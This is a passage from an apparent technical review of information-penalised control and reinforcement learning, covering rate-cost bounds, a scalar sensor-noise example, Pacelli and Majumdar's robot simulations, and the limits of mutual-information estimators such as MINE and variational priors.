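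The linear problem is easier when the controller has a memory. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) solves it for linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise (LQG) by semidefinite programming, a standard method that finds the global optimum. In *Reducing the LQG Cost with Minimal Communication* (2021), Sabag, Tian and colleagues extended this to a controller that also has its own noisy sensor, and found that even low-quality readings significantly affected how much information the link had to carry.

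For nonlinear systems, Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, proved that directed information still governs the trade-off. If F is the smallest directed information per step that achieves a given cost over n steps, a digital link needs at least F bits per step and at most

F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n.

The overhead is large for small systems. When F is 0.4 bits, the upper limit is more than 4 bits. The overhead comes from sending actual bits, so a designer who only penalises information needs to count only F.

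Computing F is hard. If the designer optimises over all rules that map complete histories to actions, the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. But the number of histories grows so fast that Atay and colleagues limited their numerical examples to four time steps and independent copies of a system with small sets of states and actions. In those examples, a system with quadratic dynamics needed more information than a linear one to achieve the same cost. He, Charalambous and Stavrou (2025), in *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints*, reduce the computation by finding an approximate policy over a short horizon and improving it during operation by looking ahead. They minimise information subject to a cost limit at each step, because an earlier method that combined cost and information in one penalised objective led to a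 nonconvex problem.

*The Path Integral Bottleneck* (Ting and Li, 2025) computes trade-off curves between performance and information for a cart that balances a pole, using both a linear and a nonlinear model. Some parts of the curves gave much more performance per unit of information than others. The method optimises one time step at a time and finds local minima, so better trade-offs may exist.

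### A scalar system with a noisy sensor

All these curves assume that the sensor behaves as the designer expected. A one-dimensional system is simple enough to show what happens when it does not. Let

x' = ax + u + w,

where w has variance 1, the cost is the variance of x, and actions are free. The representation z is the best R-bit Gaussian description of x:

z = (1 − δ)x + v, with δ = 2^(−2R).

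If P is the variance of x, the added noise v has variance δ(1 − δ)P, and the error x − z has variance δP, the smallest possible with R bits. The policy acts as if z were the state, with u = −az. The next state is then a(x − z) + w, so P = a²δP + 1, and

P = 1/(1 − a²·2^(−2R)).

This is Kostina and Hassibi's formula, solved for the cost. For an unstable system, P becomes infinite as R falls to log₂|a|, as the data-rate theorem requires.

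Now suppose the sensor reports x + n, where n is fresh noise of variance N at each step that the designer did not know about. The encoder still multiplies its input by 1 − δ and adds the same v. The next state becomes

x' = aδx − a(1 − δ)n − av + w.

Setting the variance of x' equal to the variance of x, now V, gives

V = P + a²(1 − δ)²N/(1 − a²δ²).

A tighter information limit raises the first term, the clean variance, and lowers the second, which comes from the unmodelled noise. The table gives results for a = 0.9 and N = 4. Its last two columns are for a policy that reacts to the sensor just as strongly but adds no noise of its own.

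| Information limit R (bits) | Gain, a(1 − δ) | Clean variance | Variance with sensor noise | Clean variance, no added noise | Variance with sensor noise, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4.24 | 1.00 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 3.91 | 1.00 | 3.86 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.68 | 2.70 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 1.87 | 2.67 | 1.36 | 2.17 |
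| 0.1 | 0.12 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 2.59 | 2.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

When the controller fully trusts the sensor, the unmodelled noise raises the variance from 1 to 4.24. A limit of 0.4 bits, which is close to the best for this amount of noise, reduces that to 2.67. So the information limit protects against noise that the designer left out of the model, but it raises the variance by 87% when that noise is absent. At 0.4 bits, the limited controller does better than the unlimited one only when N exceeds about 1.4, and the designer has to choose the limit without knowing N.

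A designer who knew the true noise could use a gain of 0.31 to reach a variance of 2.12, the lowest any controller can achieve with this sensor. By the formula of Li and colleagues, the sensor then supplies 0.31 bits per step, and a clean system limited to 0.31 bits per step has the same variance.

The benefit almost disappears when the system is unstable. With a = 2 and N = 1, the variance is 5.00 with no limit, 4.90 at 2 bits and 5.27 at 1.5 bits. The best limit, around 2.2 bits, still gives 4.90. The 2-bit limit reduces the variance under noise by 2%, but raises the clean variance from 1 to 1.33. An unstable system leaves little room to lower the gain, because the controller could not stabilise this one with a gain below 1. Designing for the true noise would give a variance of 4.24.

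### Low gain and low information

The information limit adds noise to the scalar controller's z, and it makes the policy react less to the sensor, since the best response to a noisy signal is a weaker one. This weaker response also protects against sensor noise that the designer didn't know about. The added noise itself gives no protection and only makes the state more variable.

The table separates the effect of lower gain from that of added noise. At 0.5 bits, the gain is half its full value, and the variance is 2.70 under sensor noise and 1.68 with a clean sensor. Halving the gain without adding noise reduces these variances to 2.27 and 1.25. Yet this second controller doesn't limit information. When the sensor is clean, its action is exactly −0.45x, from which an observer could work out x to any precision, so the mutual information between state and action is infinite. The protection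 comes from lower sensitivity to the sensor. Limiting information is one way to lower that sensitivity, but the noise it adds raises the variance.

The difference is greatest when the designer wants only a little protection. For small δ, reducing the gain by a fraction δ lowers the contribution of the sensor noise by about 2a²δN. Without added noise, this raises the clean variance by only about a²δ², so a slight reduction in gain helps however weak the sensor noise is. With the information limit, the clean variance rises by about a²δ. The limit therefore helps only if N is more than ½, that is, if the unmodelled sensor noise has more than half the variance of the disturbance w. Below that level, every information limit makes performance worse, whatever a is.

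These results are for a linear system with Gaussian noise, where a policy can reduce its information only by adding noise. An encoder for camera images can also discard whole features, such as the colour of a wall, which reduces information and sensitivity together without adding noise. The scalar example therefore doesn't rule out a larger benefit for policies that work from images, but it shows that a low I(x;z) is neither necessary for robustness to sensor noise nor the most efficient way to achieve it. Control engineers have other ways to lower sensitivity, such as assuming a noisier sensor when they design a Kalman filter.

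### A proposed limit on capability and robustness

In the scalar example, nominal performance and robustness compete for a reason one can calculate. The general limit that Tai proposed for vision-language-action models does not force this trade-off, because capability and robustness have separate upper bounds. In one of Tai's examples, the correct action is to repeat the observation, and the disturbance is independent of the observation. A policy that copies its input then reaches both bounds.

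Real models are also far below the ceilings. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, OpenVLA is 3,700 to 4,300 nats below the combined ceiling, depending on the set of tasks, and 79 to 134 nats below the encoder-specific one. Its measured robustness is only about 1 to 1.5 nats. The inequality would therefore allow a better model to improve greatly in both capability and robustness. Tai found no violation in 308 tests, but because the gaps on the real model are so large, those tests are weak evidence about whether capability and robustness compete.

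Tai's measure of robustness does not track success at the task either. On one set of tasks that vary the object to be handled, measured robustness rose from 1.34 nats under an attack of 2/255 to 1.53 under an attack of 16/255, not much more than the variation between runs. Yet Tai cites earlier experiments in which an attack of 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate from 95% to under 5%.

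## Simulations in which the model is known

Unlike the scalar system in the last section, most control problems can't be solved with formulas alone, so the designer needs an algorithm to find the penalised policy. In 2018 and 2021, Pacelli and Majumdar tested the penalty on small simulated robots whose dynamics they knew exactly. When the dynamics are known, a computer can calculate the policy from the model without training a neural network.

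### The alternating algorithm

The parts of the penalised problem depend on one another. The best encoder depends on which action follows each value of z, and the best actions depend on which states lead to each z. Both depend on how often each state occurs, which in turn depends on the policy. The 2018 algorithm of Pacelli and Majumdar starts from a guess and improves one part at a time:

1. Keep the encoder and the action map fixed, and use the model to carry the probability distribution of the state forward from the first time step to the last.
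2. Keep the state distribution and the action map fixed, and update the encoder. The new encoder follows the exponential formula given earlier, which is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics with λ as the temperature. The expected cost in that formula includes future information charges, so the algorithm computes it backwards from the last time step.
3. Keep the state distribution and the encoder fixed, and update the actions. With finitely many states and actions, the expected cost is linear in the action probabilities, so this is a linear program. One solution always gives each z the single action with the lowest expected cost, which leaves all the randomness in the encoder.

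The algorithm repeats these steps until the policy stops changing or it reaches a limit on iterations. Nothing guarantees that it will converge.

A simpler version, in which z is just the action, does have a guarantee. The designer loses nothing in this computation by simplifying, because an action cannot carry more information about the state than the z it is chosen from. Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017) had already studied penalties on the information that reaches the actions, in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They proved that if their alternating algorithm converges to a policy, that policy satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum.

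The policy the algorithm reaches may still be a poor one. In an example from Tanaka and colleagues, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action should match it, and the action then becomes the next state. There are two rounds, and λ = 1. Always playing 0 and always playing 1 are both locally optimal. Each has an even chance of a mismatch in the first round but makes the second state predictable, so the total of cost and information charge is 0.5. A third policy treats 0 and 1 alike and has a total of 0.76. It is not a local optimum, but the algorithm stays there if its first guess is perfectly balanced.

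For linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, Pacelli and Majumdar restrict the encoder to z = Cx + a + noise and the action to u = Kz + h. Every distribution is then Gaussian. The first two steps become matrix formulas, and the third minimises a convex quadratic function. For a nonlinear system, they pick a trial trajectory, approximate the dynamics near it with a linear system, solve for the best small corrections, and repeat the process from the corrected trajectory.

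Enami and Kashima (2025), in *Mutual Information Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, alternate between optimizing the policy and optimizing the overall distribution of actions. Each step has an exact formula and never raises the objective, so the objective's value converges, though not necessarily to its minimum. *Mutual Information Optimal Density Control of Linear Systems and Generalized Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) applies the same alternation to density control, where the aim is to steer the whole distribution of the state.

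All this assumes that the encoder reads the true state. In operation, Pacelli and Majumdar's robot has only sensor readings. It keeps a probability for each value of z, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every reading, and acts on the most likely z. The update requires a model of the sensor, and that model can be wrong.

### The lava problem

In the lava problem introduced earlier, the goal is in cell 3 of five and the lava in cell 5. The robot gains 5 points for entering the goal and loses 1 otherwise. At the end it gains 10 more if it is on the goal and loses 10 if it is in the lava. It starts in cell 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Its sensor reports the correct cell half the time and a random wrong cell otherwise.

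Pacelli and Majumdar allowed z three values and ran the algorithm for 30 iterations. They chose λ = 1,000, the strongest of the ten penalties they tried. The gap between ending on the goal and ending in the lava is 20 points, and exp(−20/1,000) is 0.98. The encoder therefore picks a disastrous z nearly as often as a good one, and z contains almost no information about the cell. The algorithm can then do no better than find the best fixed sequence of moves, which is the open-loop policy described earlier:

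| Starting cell | Left | Left | Left | Right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The robot does not need its sensor, because pushing against the wall at the left end brings it to cell 1 from any starting cell. The only way into the lava is to move right from cell 4, and this robot moves right only from cells 1 and 2. It always takes five moves to reach the goal, whereas a robot that could see its cell would need 1.3 on average. If it starts in cell 4, it crosses the goal on its first move and has to come back.

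In 500 simulated runs, this policy scored better and more consistently than a controller that estimated the most likely cell and made the best move for that cell. The second controller did worse because a wrong reading can send its robot into the lava. Suppose that robot takes one reading before it moves, and its filter uses the sensor's true accuracy. When it starts in cell 4, half its readings are wrong, and after any wrong reading the most likely cell is 1 or 2, so it moves right, into the lava. This happens in 15% of all runs on the first move alone.

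The comparison supports acting on the full range of possibilities, but a designer can do that without an information penalty. For a problem this small, a computer can find the exact optimal policy under partial observation, which cannot do worse on average than a fixed sequence of moves. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) later computed the optimum for a slightly different lava problem in about 20 seconds for each level of sensor accuracy.

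In their version the robot may start in any of the four safe cells and stops when it reaches the goal. The moves left, right, right then reach the goal from every start and earn an average of 3.425 points. Majumdar and colleagues proved that no policy can earn more than 3.5 with a useless sensor, and a direct calculation gives 4.1 for a robot that always sees its cell. Perfect sensing would add only about 20% to the score, so a policy that ignores its sensor does unusually well on the lava problem.

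The 2018 test also provides little evidence about intermediate penalties. Pacelli and Majumdar spaced their ten values of 1/λ evenly, so the next strongest penalty after 1,000 was about 9. The policy they tested was open-loop, so its success does not show that keeping a little information is better than keeping all of it.

### The hopping robot

The second test in the 2018 paper uses a standard model of running, a mass on a single springy leg. At each touchdown, the state consists of the robot's horizontal position, the angle of its leg, and two velocities. The only action is a change to the leg's angle at the next touchdown. The robot should be 3.2 metres from the origin after three hops.

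Pacelli and Majumdar chose the penalty by the same rule as before. This time it was the second strongest of ten, with λ about 0.043.

The robot was given a wrong description of its sensor. The assumed errors in the four readings were independent, each with a variance of 0.0001. The true error covariance was 0.001·SᵀS, where S was a 4 × 4 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1, different in each of 500 trials. On average, the true variance was about 13 times the assumed one, and the errors tended to go in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.75.

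The baseline combined a Kalman filter, which estimates the full state, with a controller optimised for the linearised dynamics. This conventional design is locally optimal when the noise model is correct, but its performance deteriorated rapidly when the noise model was wrong. The penalised policy remained accurate in that case and varied less from run to run.

The conventional design's trouble in this test began with its filter, which assumed far too little sensor noise. Before the first reading, the robot's uncertainty about each state variable has a variance of 0.001. The filter assumes a noise variance of 0.0001, so it gives the reading a weight of 91%. Under the true noise, the resulting estimate has an average error variance of 0.00111, which is worse than ignoring the sensor. A filter set for the average true noise would give the reading a weight of 43% and reduce the error variance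 to about 0.00057. Pacelli and Majumdar did not test a filter with a more cautious setting.

They also report that the penalised policy needed only a one-dimensional z, although the state has four dimensions. This is less of a discovery than it seems. Their condition for the best encoder is

C = −(1/λ)·Σ·KᵀBᵀPA,

where Σ is the covariance of the encoder's noise, A and B describe the linearised dynamics, and P describes how future cost depends on the state. The robot has one action, so B has one column, and C cannot have a rank above one at any λ. Even without a penalty, a linear controller with one action responds to a single weighted sum of the state variables. What differs is the filter, which tracks one number here and four in the conventional design. To find out whether the robustness came from the penalty or from the smaller filter, one would have to run the same filter with λ near zero,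 and the paper has no such run.

### A narrow gap and a wide one

In their 2021 simulations, Pacelli and Majumdar penalized departures from a default distribution of actions, using the penalty from their work on differential privacy. In the first simulation, a robot must cross a square room to a goal behind a barrier. The direct route passes through a narrow gap in the barrier, and a longer route passes through a wide gap. The cost is the length of the path, or infinity if the robot hits anything.

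The controller generates many random paths from the default distribution and gives each a weight of exp(−cost/λ). If all paths through a gap have about the same length L, and random motion gets through that gap to the goal with probability p, the robot chooses that route with a probability proportional to

p·exp(−L/λ).

Suppose random motion is ten times as likely to succeed through the wide gap as through the narrow one, and the detour adds 0.3 to the path length. At λ = 0.05, the robot is about 40 times as likely to take the narrow gap as the wide one. At λ = 0.13, the two routes are equally likely, and at λ = 0.5, the robot is more than 5 times as likely to take the wide gap. Pacelli and Majumdar found the same kind of switch in their simulation as they strengthened the penalty.

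The simulation is presented as a demonstration of robustness, but no reported run gives the robot a faulty estimate of its position. The formula has no term for sensor error either. It favours the wide gap because more random paths fit through it. A route through a wider gap will usually tolerate position errors too, so the conclusion is plausible, but the simulation only shows which route the robot takes.

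Stefan, Pedram and colleagues (2020), in *Rationally Inattentive Path-Planning via RRT*, reached a similar result with a planner that does represent position errors. The robot's uncertainty about its position grows as it travels, and the whole region it might occupy must stay clear of obstacles. The planner minimises the distance travelled plus a penalty for each bit of information the robot must get from sensing to shrink that region. In open space, the best plan is to travel without sensing and take one measurement on arrival. Among obstacles, a large penalty per bit makes the planner choose a longer route with more clearance. The link between low information and tolerance of position errors is explicit here, because a route that needs few measurements is one where the robot can safely be unsure of its position.

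### The quadrotor

In the last of these simulations, Pacelli and Majumdar measured how well a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, performs with faulty estimates. It weighs 30 grams and moves only in a vertical plane, so its state consists of two positions, a tilt angle and their three rates of change. It starts about a metre to the side of its hovering point and a metre below it, and has 13 steps of 0.3 seconds to settle there. At each step, the controller receives the true state plus fresh Gaussian error.

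For the linearised dynamics, they compared the penalised controller with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which is optimal when the estimates are exact. The LQR was best without estimation error, but with error the penalised controller had a lower cost when λ was chosen well, and the best λ rose as the error grew. Similarly, in the scalar system of the last section with a = 0.9, the best information limit falls from about 1.2 bits to 0.4 bits as the variance of the unmodelled sensor noise rises from 1 to 4.

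The paper's formulas explain the pattern. With a single state variable and a single action, the controller's gain is

abP / (r + b²P + λ/s),

where a and b describe the dynamics, r is the price of control effort, P measures how steeply future cost rises with the state, and s is the variance of the default action. Setting λ to zero gives the LQR. For a given P, raising λ reduces the gain just as a higher r would, and a lower gain passes less of the estimation error on to the rotors. The penalty also adds noise to the action, with variance λ/(r + b²P + λ/s), which a higher r would not do. An LQR with a higher price on control effort would therefore have been an informative baseline, but the study did not include one.

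The nonlinear case has no exact solution, so Pacelli and Majumdar used a form of model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead from the current estimate, carries out the first action and then plans again. Over 100 trials, some intermediate penalty again did better than none when the estimates contained errors, but the best λ no longer rose steadily with the error. They suggest this is because their method only approximates the controller's true distribution of actions. The designer therefore has no rule for setting λ. Even in the linear case, they found the best λ by trying many values at each error level, which a designer who does not know the error cannot do.

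Both baselines treated each noisy estimate as exact and used no filter. This was a serious handicap. The simulated dynamics were deterministic, so every reading was evidence about the starting state, and a filter could have combined the readings.

The vehicle also needed little sensing. The growth factors of its linearised dynamics are all 1, so the minimum information rate given by the data-rate theorem is zero. The starting state varied only slightly between runs, so a fixed plan for the average start would bring the linearised vehicle to within about 13 cm of the right place sideways and 11 cm vertically (one standard deviation). Pacelli and Majumdar built the default distribution from the actions the LQR would take from those starting states, so it already contained such a plan.

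### The choice of test problems

None of the baselines in these studies was built for robustness. The hopping robot's conventional controller used a wrong noise model, the quadrotor's controllers assumed no noise, and the lava robot's controller discarded its uncertainty. The penalised policies beat designs that relied too heavily on their estimates, but the simulations did not compare them with a cautious filter or a robust controller.

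The test problems also favoured policies that sense little. If the wall in the lava problem were a second lava pit, no fixed sequence of moves could bring the robot safely to the goal from all three starting cells, because its three possible positions would stay the same distance apart. A strong enough penalty would then make the policy fail however good the sensor was.

*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) describes a similar risk for policies that hedge against volatility. A policy that cannot distinguish calm periods from turbulent ones may be more defensive than necessary in calm periods, which can look like robustness. It may also hedge too little in turbulent periods, when under-hedging does the most harm. The argument is theoretical, but it applies to any test that covers only conditions in which caution does little harm.

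In small problems, unlike realistic ones, a researcher can trace why a policy succeeds and calculate how far it is from the best possible. But these problems can't be used to test whether the penalty makes a policy ignore irrelevant scenery, because every variable of the hopping robot and the quadrotor affects the task. Camera images contain a lot of irrelevant detail, but no one can write down the probability of every image a camera might produce. Pacelli and Majumdar gave this as the reason for abandoning the model-based algorithm in 2020 and training neural networks instead.

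## How the penalty is computed for a neural network

Training a neural network with the information penalty requires estimating how much information the representation z keeps and adjusting the network's weights to reduce that amount. The three methods in this section each replace the mutual information with a quantity a computer can calculate, and the choice of method affects what the policy learns.

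### Why samples are not enough

When the state and representation have many dimensions, it is impractical to measure mutual information by simply counting how often each combination of their values occurs. In the ball-catching task of Pacelli and Majumdar, the state has five numbers and the representation z has eight. Dividing each number into ten ranges would give 10¹³ combinations, far more than any set of trial runs could fill. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the total number of dimensions, and that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten.

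More sophisticated methods are also limited. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) covers any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. It proves that when N is at least 50, the bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. That is about 17 nats for 500 samples, and certifying 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

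To limit the information an encoder keeps, a designer needs an upper bound on it, and samples alone cannot provide one. Suppose an encoder ignores a continuous state except once in a million steps, when it copies the state exactly. The mutual information is infinite, but 99% of the time a set of 10,000 samples would include no copied state. Computing an upper bound therefore requires knowing how the encoder works.

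### A neural estimator inside policy gradient

In their 2020 paper, Pacelli and Majumdar used the mutual information neural estimator (MINE), which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. It rearranges the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the tool behind the 2018 robustness theorem:

I(x;z) ≥ E_real[F(x,z)] − log E_shuffled[exp F(x,z)].

F is a neural network that scores pairs, each made up of a state and a representation. In a real pair, the encoder produced the representation from that state, while in a shuffled pair the representation comes from another run. Training adjusts F to maximize the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when F is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's frequency among real pairs to its frequency among shuffled pairs, plus any constant.

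Suppose z correctly encodes whether a ball will land in front or behind. The best F gives a score of ln 2 to pairs that agree and a very large negative score to pairs that disagree. The first term is then 0.69 and the second is zero, so the estimate is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. An untrained F that gives every pair the same score gives an estimate of zero.

Pacelli and Majumdar combined MINE with policy gradient, a method that runs a policy many times and makes the choices that led to low costs more likely. Their training loop has four steps:

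1. Run the current policy a few hundred times and record the states, representations and actions.
2. For each time step, train a separate F on the recorded pairs until its estimate stops rising.
3. Hold every F fixed. Adjust the encoder and the action map to reduce the cost, and adjust the encoder to reduce the estimated information as well.
4. Repeat until the penalised objective stops improving.

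The encoder's output is random, so the third step needs a technique called reparameterisation. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program computes z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise drawn outside the network. The program can then hold ε fixed and calculate how a small change in the network's weights affects z.

Pacelli and Majumdar simplify the gradient of the information term by treating the states and observations as independent of the policy. The term therefore trains the encoder to discard details but does not train the policy to reach situations that require less information.

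The method is also slow. In a task where a robot arm grasps a mug, the estimator took 500,000 training rounds before the first policy update and 100,000 before each later one, and its output was still noisy. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a separate estimator for every time step may not scale to long tasks.

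A more basic problem is that MINE approximates a lower bound. This is useful for increasing information, because raising the bound guarantees more of it. When the aim is to reduce information, the estimate can fall either because z keeps less or because F no longer detects what z keeps, and training rewards the encoder in both cases. Retraining F after each policy update helps only if F can learn the new code. In Pacelli and Majumdar's lava task, F was smaller than the policy's networks, with 32 units in each hidden layer compared with their 64.

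In practice the estimate is not a reliable lower bound. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, showed that computing the logarithmic term from a finite sample gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the estimate's variance can grow exponentially with the true information. They also found that existing estimators violate basic rules such as the data-processing inequality. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof of a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues, which stated that a moderate number of samples is enough.

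Pacelli and Majumdar's selection rule makes this worse. Among the training stages whose cost was acceptable, they kept the policy with the lowest information estimate. Because the estimates are noisy, this favours stages where the estimate happened to be too low. They smoothed the estimates in the grasping task, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Their policies may still have kept little information, but the estimates are weak evidence of that.

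Neural estimators have improved since then. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that these estimators can be reliable when a few underlying variables account for the dependence. Their procedure handled 500-dimensional data with as few as 256 samples and flagged unreliable estimates. Ball catching has only five state variables, so it may be a favourable case. However, these tests used fixed data, whereas a penalised encoder keeps changing in ways that lower the estimate. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of estimator and found that none was best in every case.

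### An upper bound with a fixed prior

The designer chooses the encoder's form, so the probability p(z|y) of each representation given an observation is known. What is unknown is p(z), the overall distribution of representations. The variational upper bound replaces it with a distribution q(z) that the designer picks, called the prior:

average over y of D( p(z|y) ‖ q(z) ) = I(y;z) + D( p(z) ‖ q(z) ).

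The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is at least I(y;z). For a Gaussian encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the charge for each coordinate of z is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

The penalty is zero when the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1, whatever the observation. The program computes it directly from the encoder's output, without a second network. A low average penalty guarantees that I(y;z) is low under the training conditions.

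The excess D(p(z)‖q(z)) can be large if the prior is a poor match. Suppose the encoder represents a ball's side as a mean of +3 or −3, with σ = 1. The representation contains at most 0.69 nats of information, but the penalty is 4.5 nats. Dividing z by √10 reduces the penalty to 1.15 nats without changing the information. The remaining gap of about 0.46 nats arises because z forms two clusters, while the prior is a single bell curve. Part of the penalty therefore depends on the shape of the representation, and the effective weight on information differs from λ.

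Poole and colleagues describe a way to reduce this excess. For each observation in a batch, the prior is the average of the encoder's distributions for the other observations. Including the observation itself in the average gives a lower bound, so the designer can see the range in which the information lies. The lower bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 5.3 nats for a batch of 200.

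Lu and colleagues used the fixed Gaussian prior to train controllers for simulated robots. Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, also used a fixed prior, but their training method does not require a Gaussian encoder. They aimed to learn from fewer trials and used MINE only to monitor the information.

MINE avoids the excess and works with encoders whose probabilities cannot be computed, but its benefit in the original comparison was small. Using the same kind of Gaussian encoder for both methods, Belghazi and colleagues reported digit-recognition error rates of 1.11% for MINE and 1.13% for the variational bound. A different encoder lowered MINE's rate to 1.01%.

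### A prior predicted from the past

A fixed prior charges for the same fact again at every time step. If a car ahead is moving steadily, its position is hardly news, but the policy pays for it in full each time. Robust Predictable Control, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, avoids this by using the predictor described earlier, m, as the prior. If y′ and z′ are the next observation and representation, the modified reward is

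r(x,u) − λ·[ log p(z′|y′) − log m(z′|z,u) ].

Eysenbach and colleagues compare the penalty to paying for the bits in an observation and getting a refund for those the policy predicted. Suppose z encodes the other car's position as 2, with a spread of 0.1. The average penalty is 3.8 nats under a standard Gaussian prior, but only 0.125 nats if m predicts 1.95 with the same spread.

The penalty is part of the reward, so it also affects which situations the policy steers toward. In heavy traffic, m might have to allow for a spread of 0.5. The penalty is then 1.1 nats per step, about nine times the penalty on the open road, even when m's central prediction is exactly right. Training takes later penalties into account, so the policy can learn to give up some reward now to avoid an unpredictable stretch of road.

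In a driving simulator, Eysenbach and colleagues found that policies with a tight information limit overtook fewer cars and kept a greater distance from the car in front. The policy used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided those situations by staying more than 30 metres back. Adding a penalty based on a fixed prior to the reward can also change behaviour, but it favours situations whose representations lie near the centre of the prior, whether or not those situations are predictable.

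Because the penalty excludes information the policy could already predict, a low penalty does not imply a low I(x;z). In a fully predictable world, the policy could incur a penalty once to learn the state, then track it with almost no further penalty. The penalty measures how much the policy depends on new observations, which is what matters when readings go missing. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding surprises can be a drawback during training, since the most informative situations may be the hardest to predict.

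### Hard limits on the representation

A designer can also restrict z without penalising information. The simplest way is to give z few dimensions, but a single real number can carry unlimited information if the encoder adds no noise. Passing only a few tokens, the vectors in which many image models store what they have extracted, has the same problem. Sixteen tokens of 512 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 131,072 bits.

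If z must be one of K discrete codes, it carries at most log₂K bits per step. *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck* combines discrete codes with a variational bottleneck and builds z from several separate parts. Eight parts with 64 possible codes each would carry at most 48 bits per step. Such a limit holds for every distribution of observations, including corrupted ones, whereas the information penalty controls an average over the training conditions.

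A hard limit doesn't push the policy to drop irrelevant details that fit within it. A penalty on each bit does, and it also lets training determine how many dimensions the policy uses. Eysenbach and colleagues gave z 50 dimensions in a running task, and the policy used ten of them with a limit of 10 bits and two with a limit of 0.3 bits. With either approach, corrupting one of the remaining bits can still reverse an action.

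### Which information to charge for

Pacelli and Majumdar's estimator compares z with the true state, which a simulator can supply, so it penalises I(x;z). The fixed and predicted priors penalise information about whatever the encoder receives, which is I(y;z) for a policy that works from images. Only I(y;z) penalises details unrelated to the state. If the wall has one of 16 equally likely textures, recording which one adds 4 bits to I(y;z) and nothing to I(x;z).

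An I(x;z) penalty can even leave the policy dependent on the texture. With λ = 1, the best fielder in the earlier example steps the wrong way 27% of the time, because random errors reduce the information in z. The encoder could produce those errors with its own noise, or it could err whenever the wall has one of a set of textures that appear 27% of the time. The cost and I(x;z) are the same either way, but in a stadium with one of those textures, a fielder whose errors depend on the wall always steps the wrong way. I(y;z) is 0.16 bits if the errors come from the encoder's own noise and 1 bit if they depend on the wall.

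This is a good reason to penalise I(y;z) when scenery may change. The remaining objection, that I(y;z) is hard to estimate for images, applies to MINE. With a variational bound, I(y;z) is easier to handle than I(x;z), because the encoder's formula gives p(z|y) directly, whereas computing p(z|x) would require averaging over every image a state might produce. *CLUB* (2020) notes that if a second network approximates such a conditional probability, the result may no longer be an upper bound. Bounding I(y;z) also limits I(x;z), because I(x;z) cannot exceed I(y;z) when z depends only on the current observation.

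Neither penalty can directly limit the information a policy keeps about something that never varies in training. Pacelli and Majumdar trained their ball catcher in front of a single red-brick wall, so the choice of texture carried no information. If the penalty made the policy more robust to other walls, it did so indirectly, for example by making the policy react less strongly to the image as a whole. To limit the information kept about the texture itself, a designer has to penalise I(y;z) and vary the walls during training.

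*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead penalises only the information that reaches the actions. The representation can then keep irrelevant details without penalty, as long as they do not affect the action.

### When the cheapest cue is fragile

The penalty measures how much information the policy keeps and ignores how likely the source of that information is to fail. Suppose a robot must move left or right. A signal lamp always shows the correct direction during training, but it may be rewired later. A touch sensor is right 90% of the time, both during training and afterwards.

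| Policy | Wrong moves in training | I(x;z), bits | I(y;z), bits | Wrong moves if the lamp is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Follow the lamp, with 10% random errors | 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Follow the touch sensor | 10% | 0.53 | 1 | 10% |

With I(y;z), following the lamp with deliberate errors incurs a smaller penalty than following the touch sensor and works equally well in training. Raising λ makes the policy follow the fragile lamp cue less reliably, but never makes it switch to the touch sensor, which would have saved the robot.

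I(x;z) is the same for the last two policies, because the touch sensor's errors reduce the information about the state just as deliberate errors do. I(y;z) counts those errors as information to be removed. So I(y;z), which better discourages dependence on scenery, also favours a clean but fragile sensor over a noisy but dependable one. Training with occasional lamp failures would correct this, but the designer would have to know that the lamp might fail.

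### Choosing λ

In 2020, Pacelli and Majumdar again chose λ by sweeping over values and limiting the cost, this time using the MINE estimate to pick among the acceptable policies. For ball catching, they tried values from 16 to 40 and accepted a nominal cost of up to 24, compared with about 9 for the ordinary policy.

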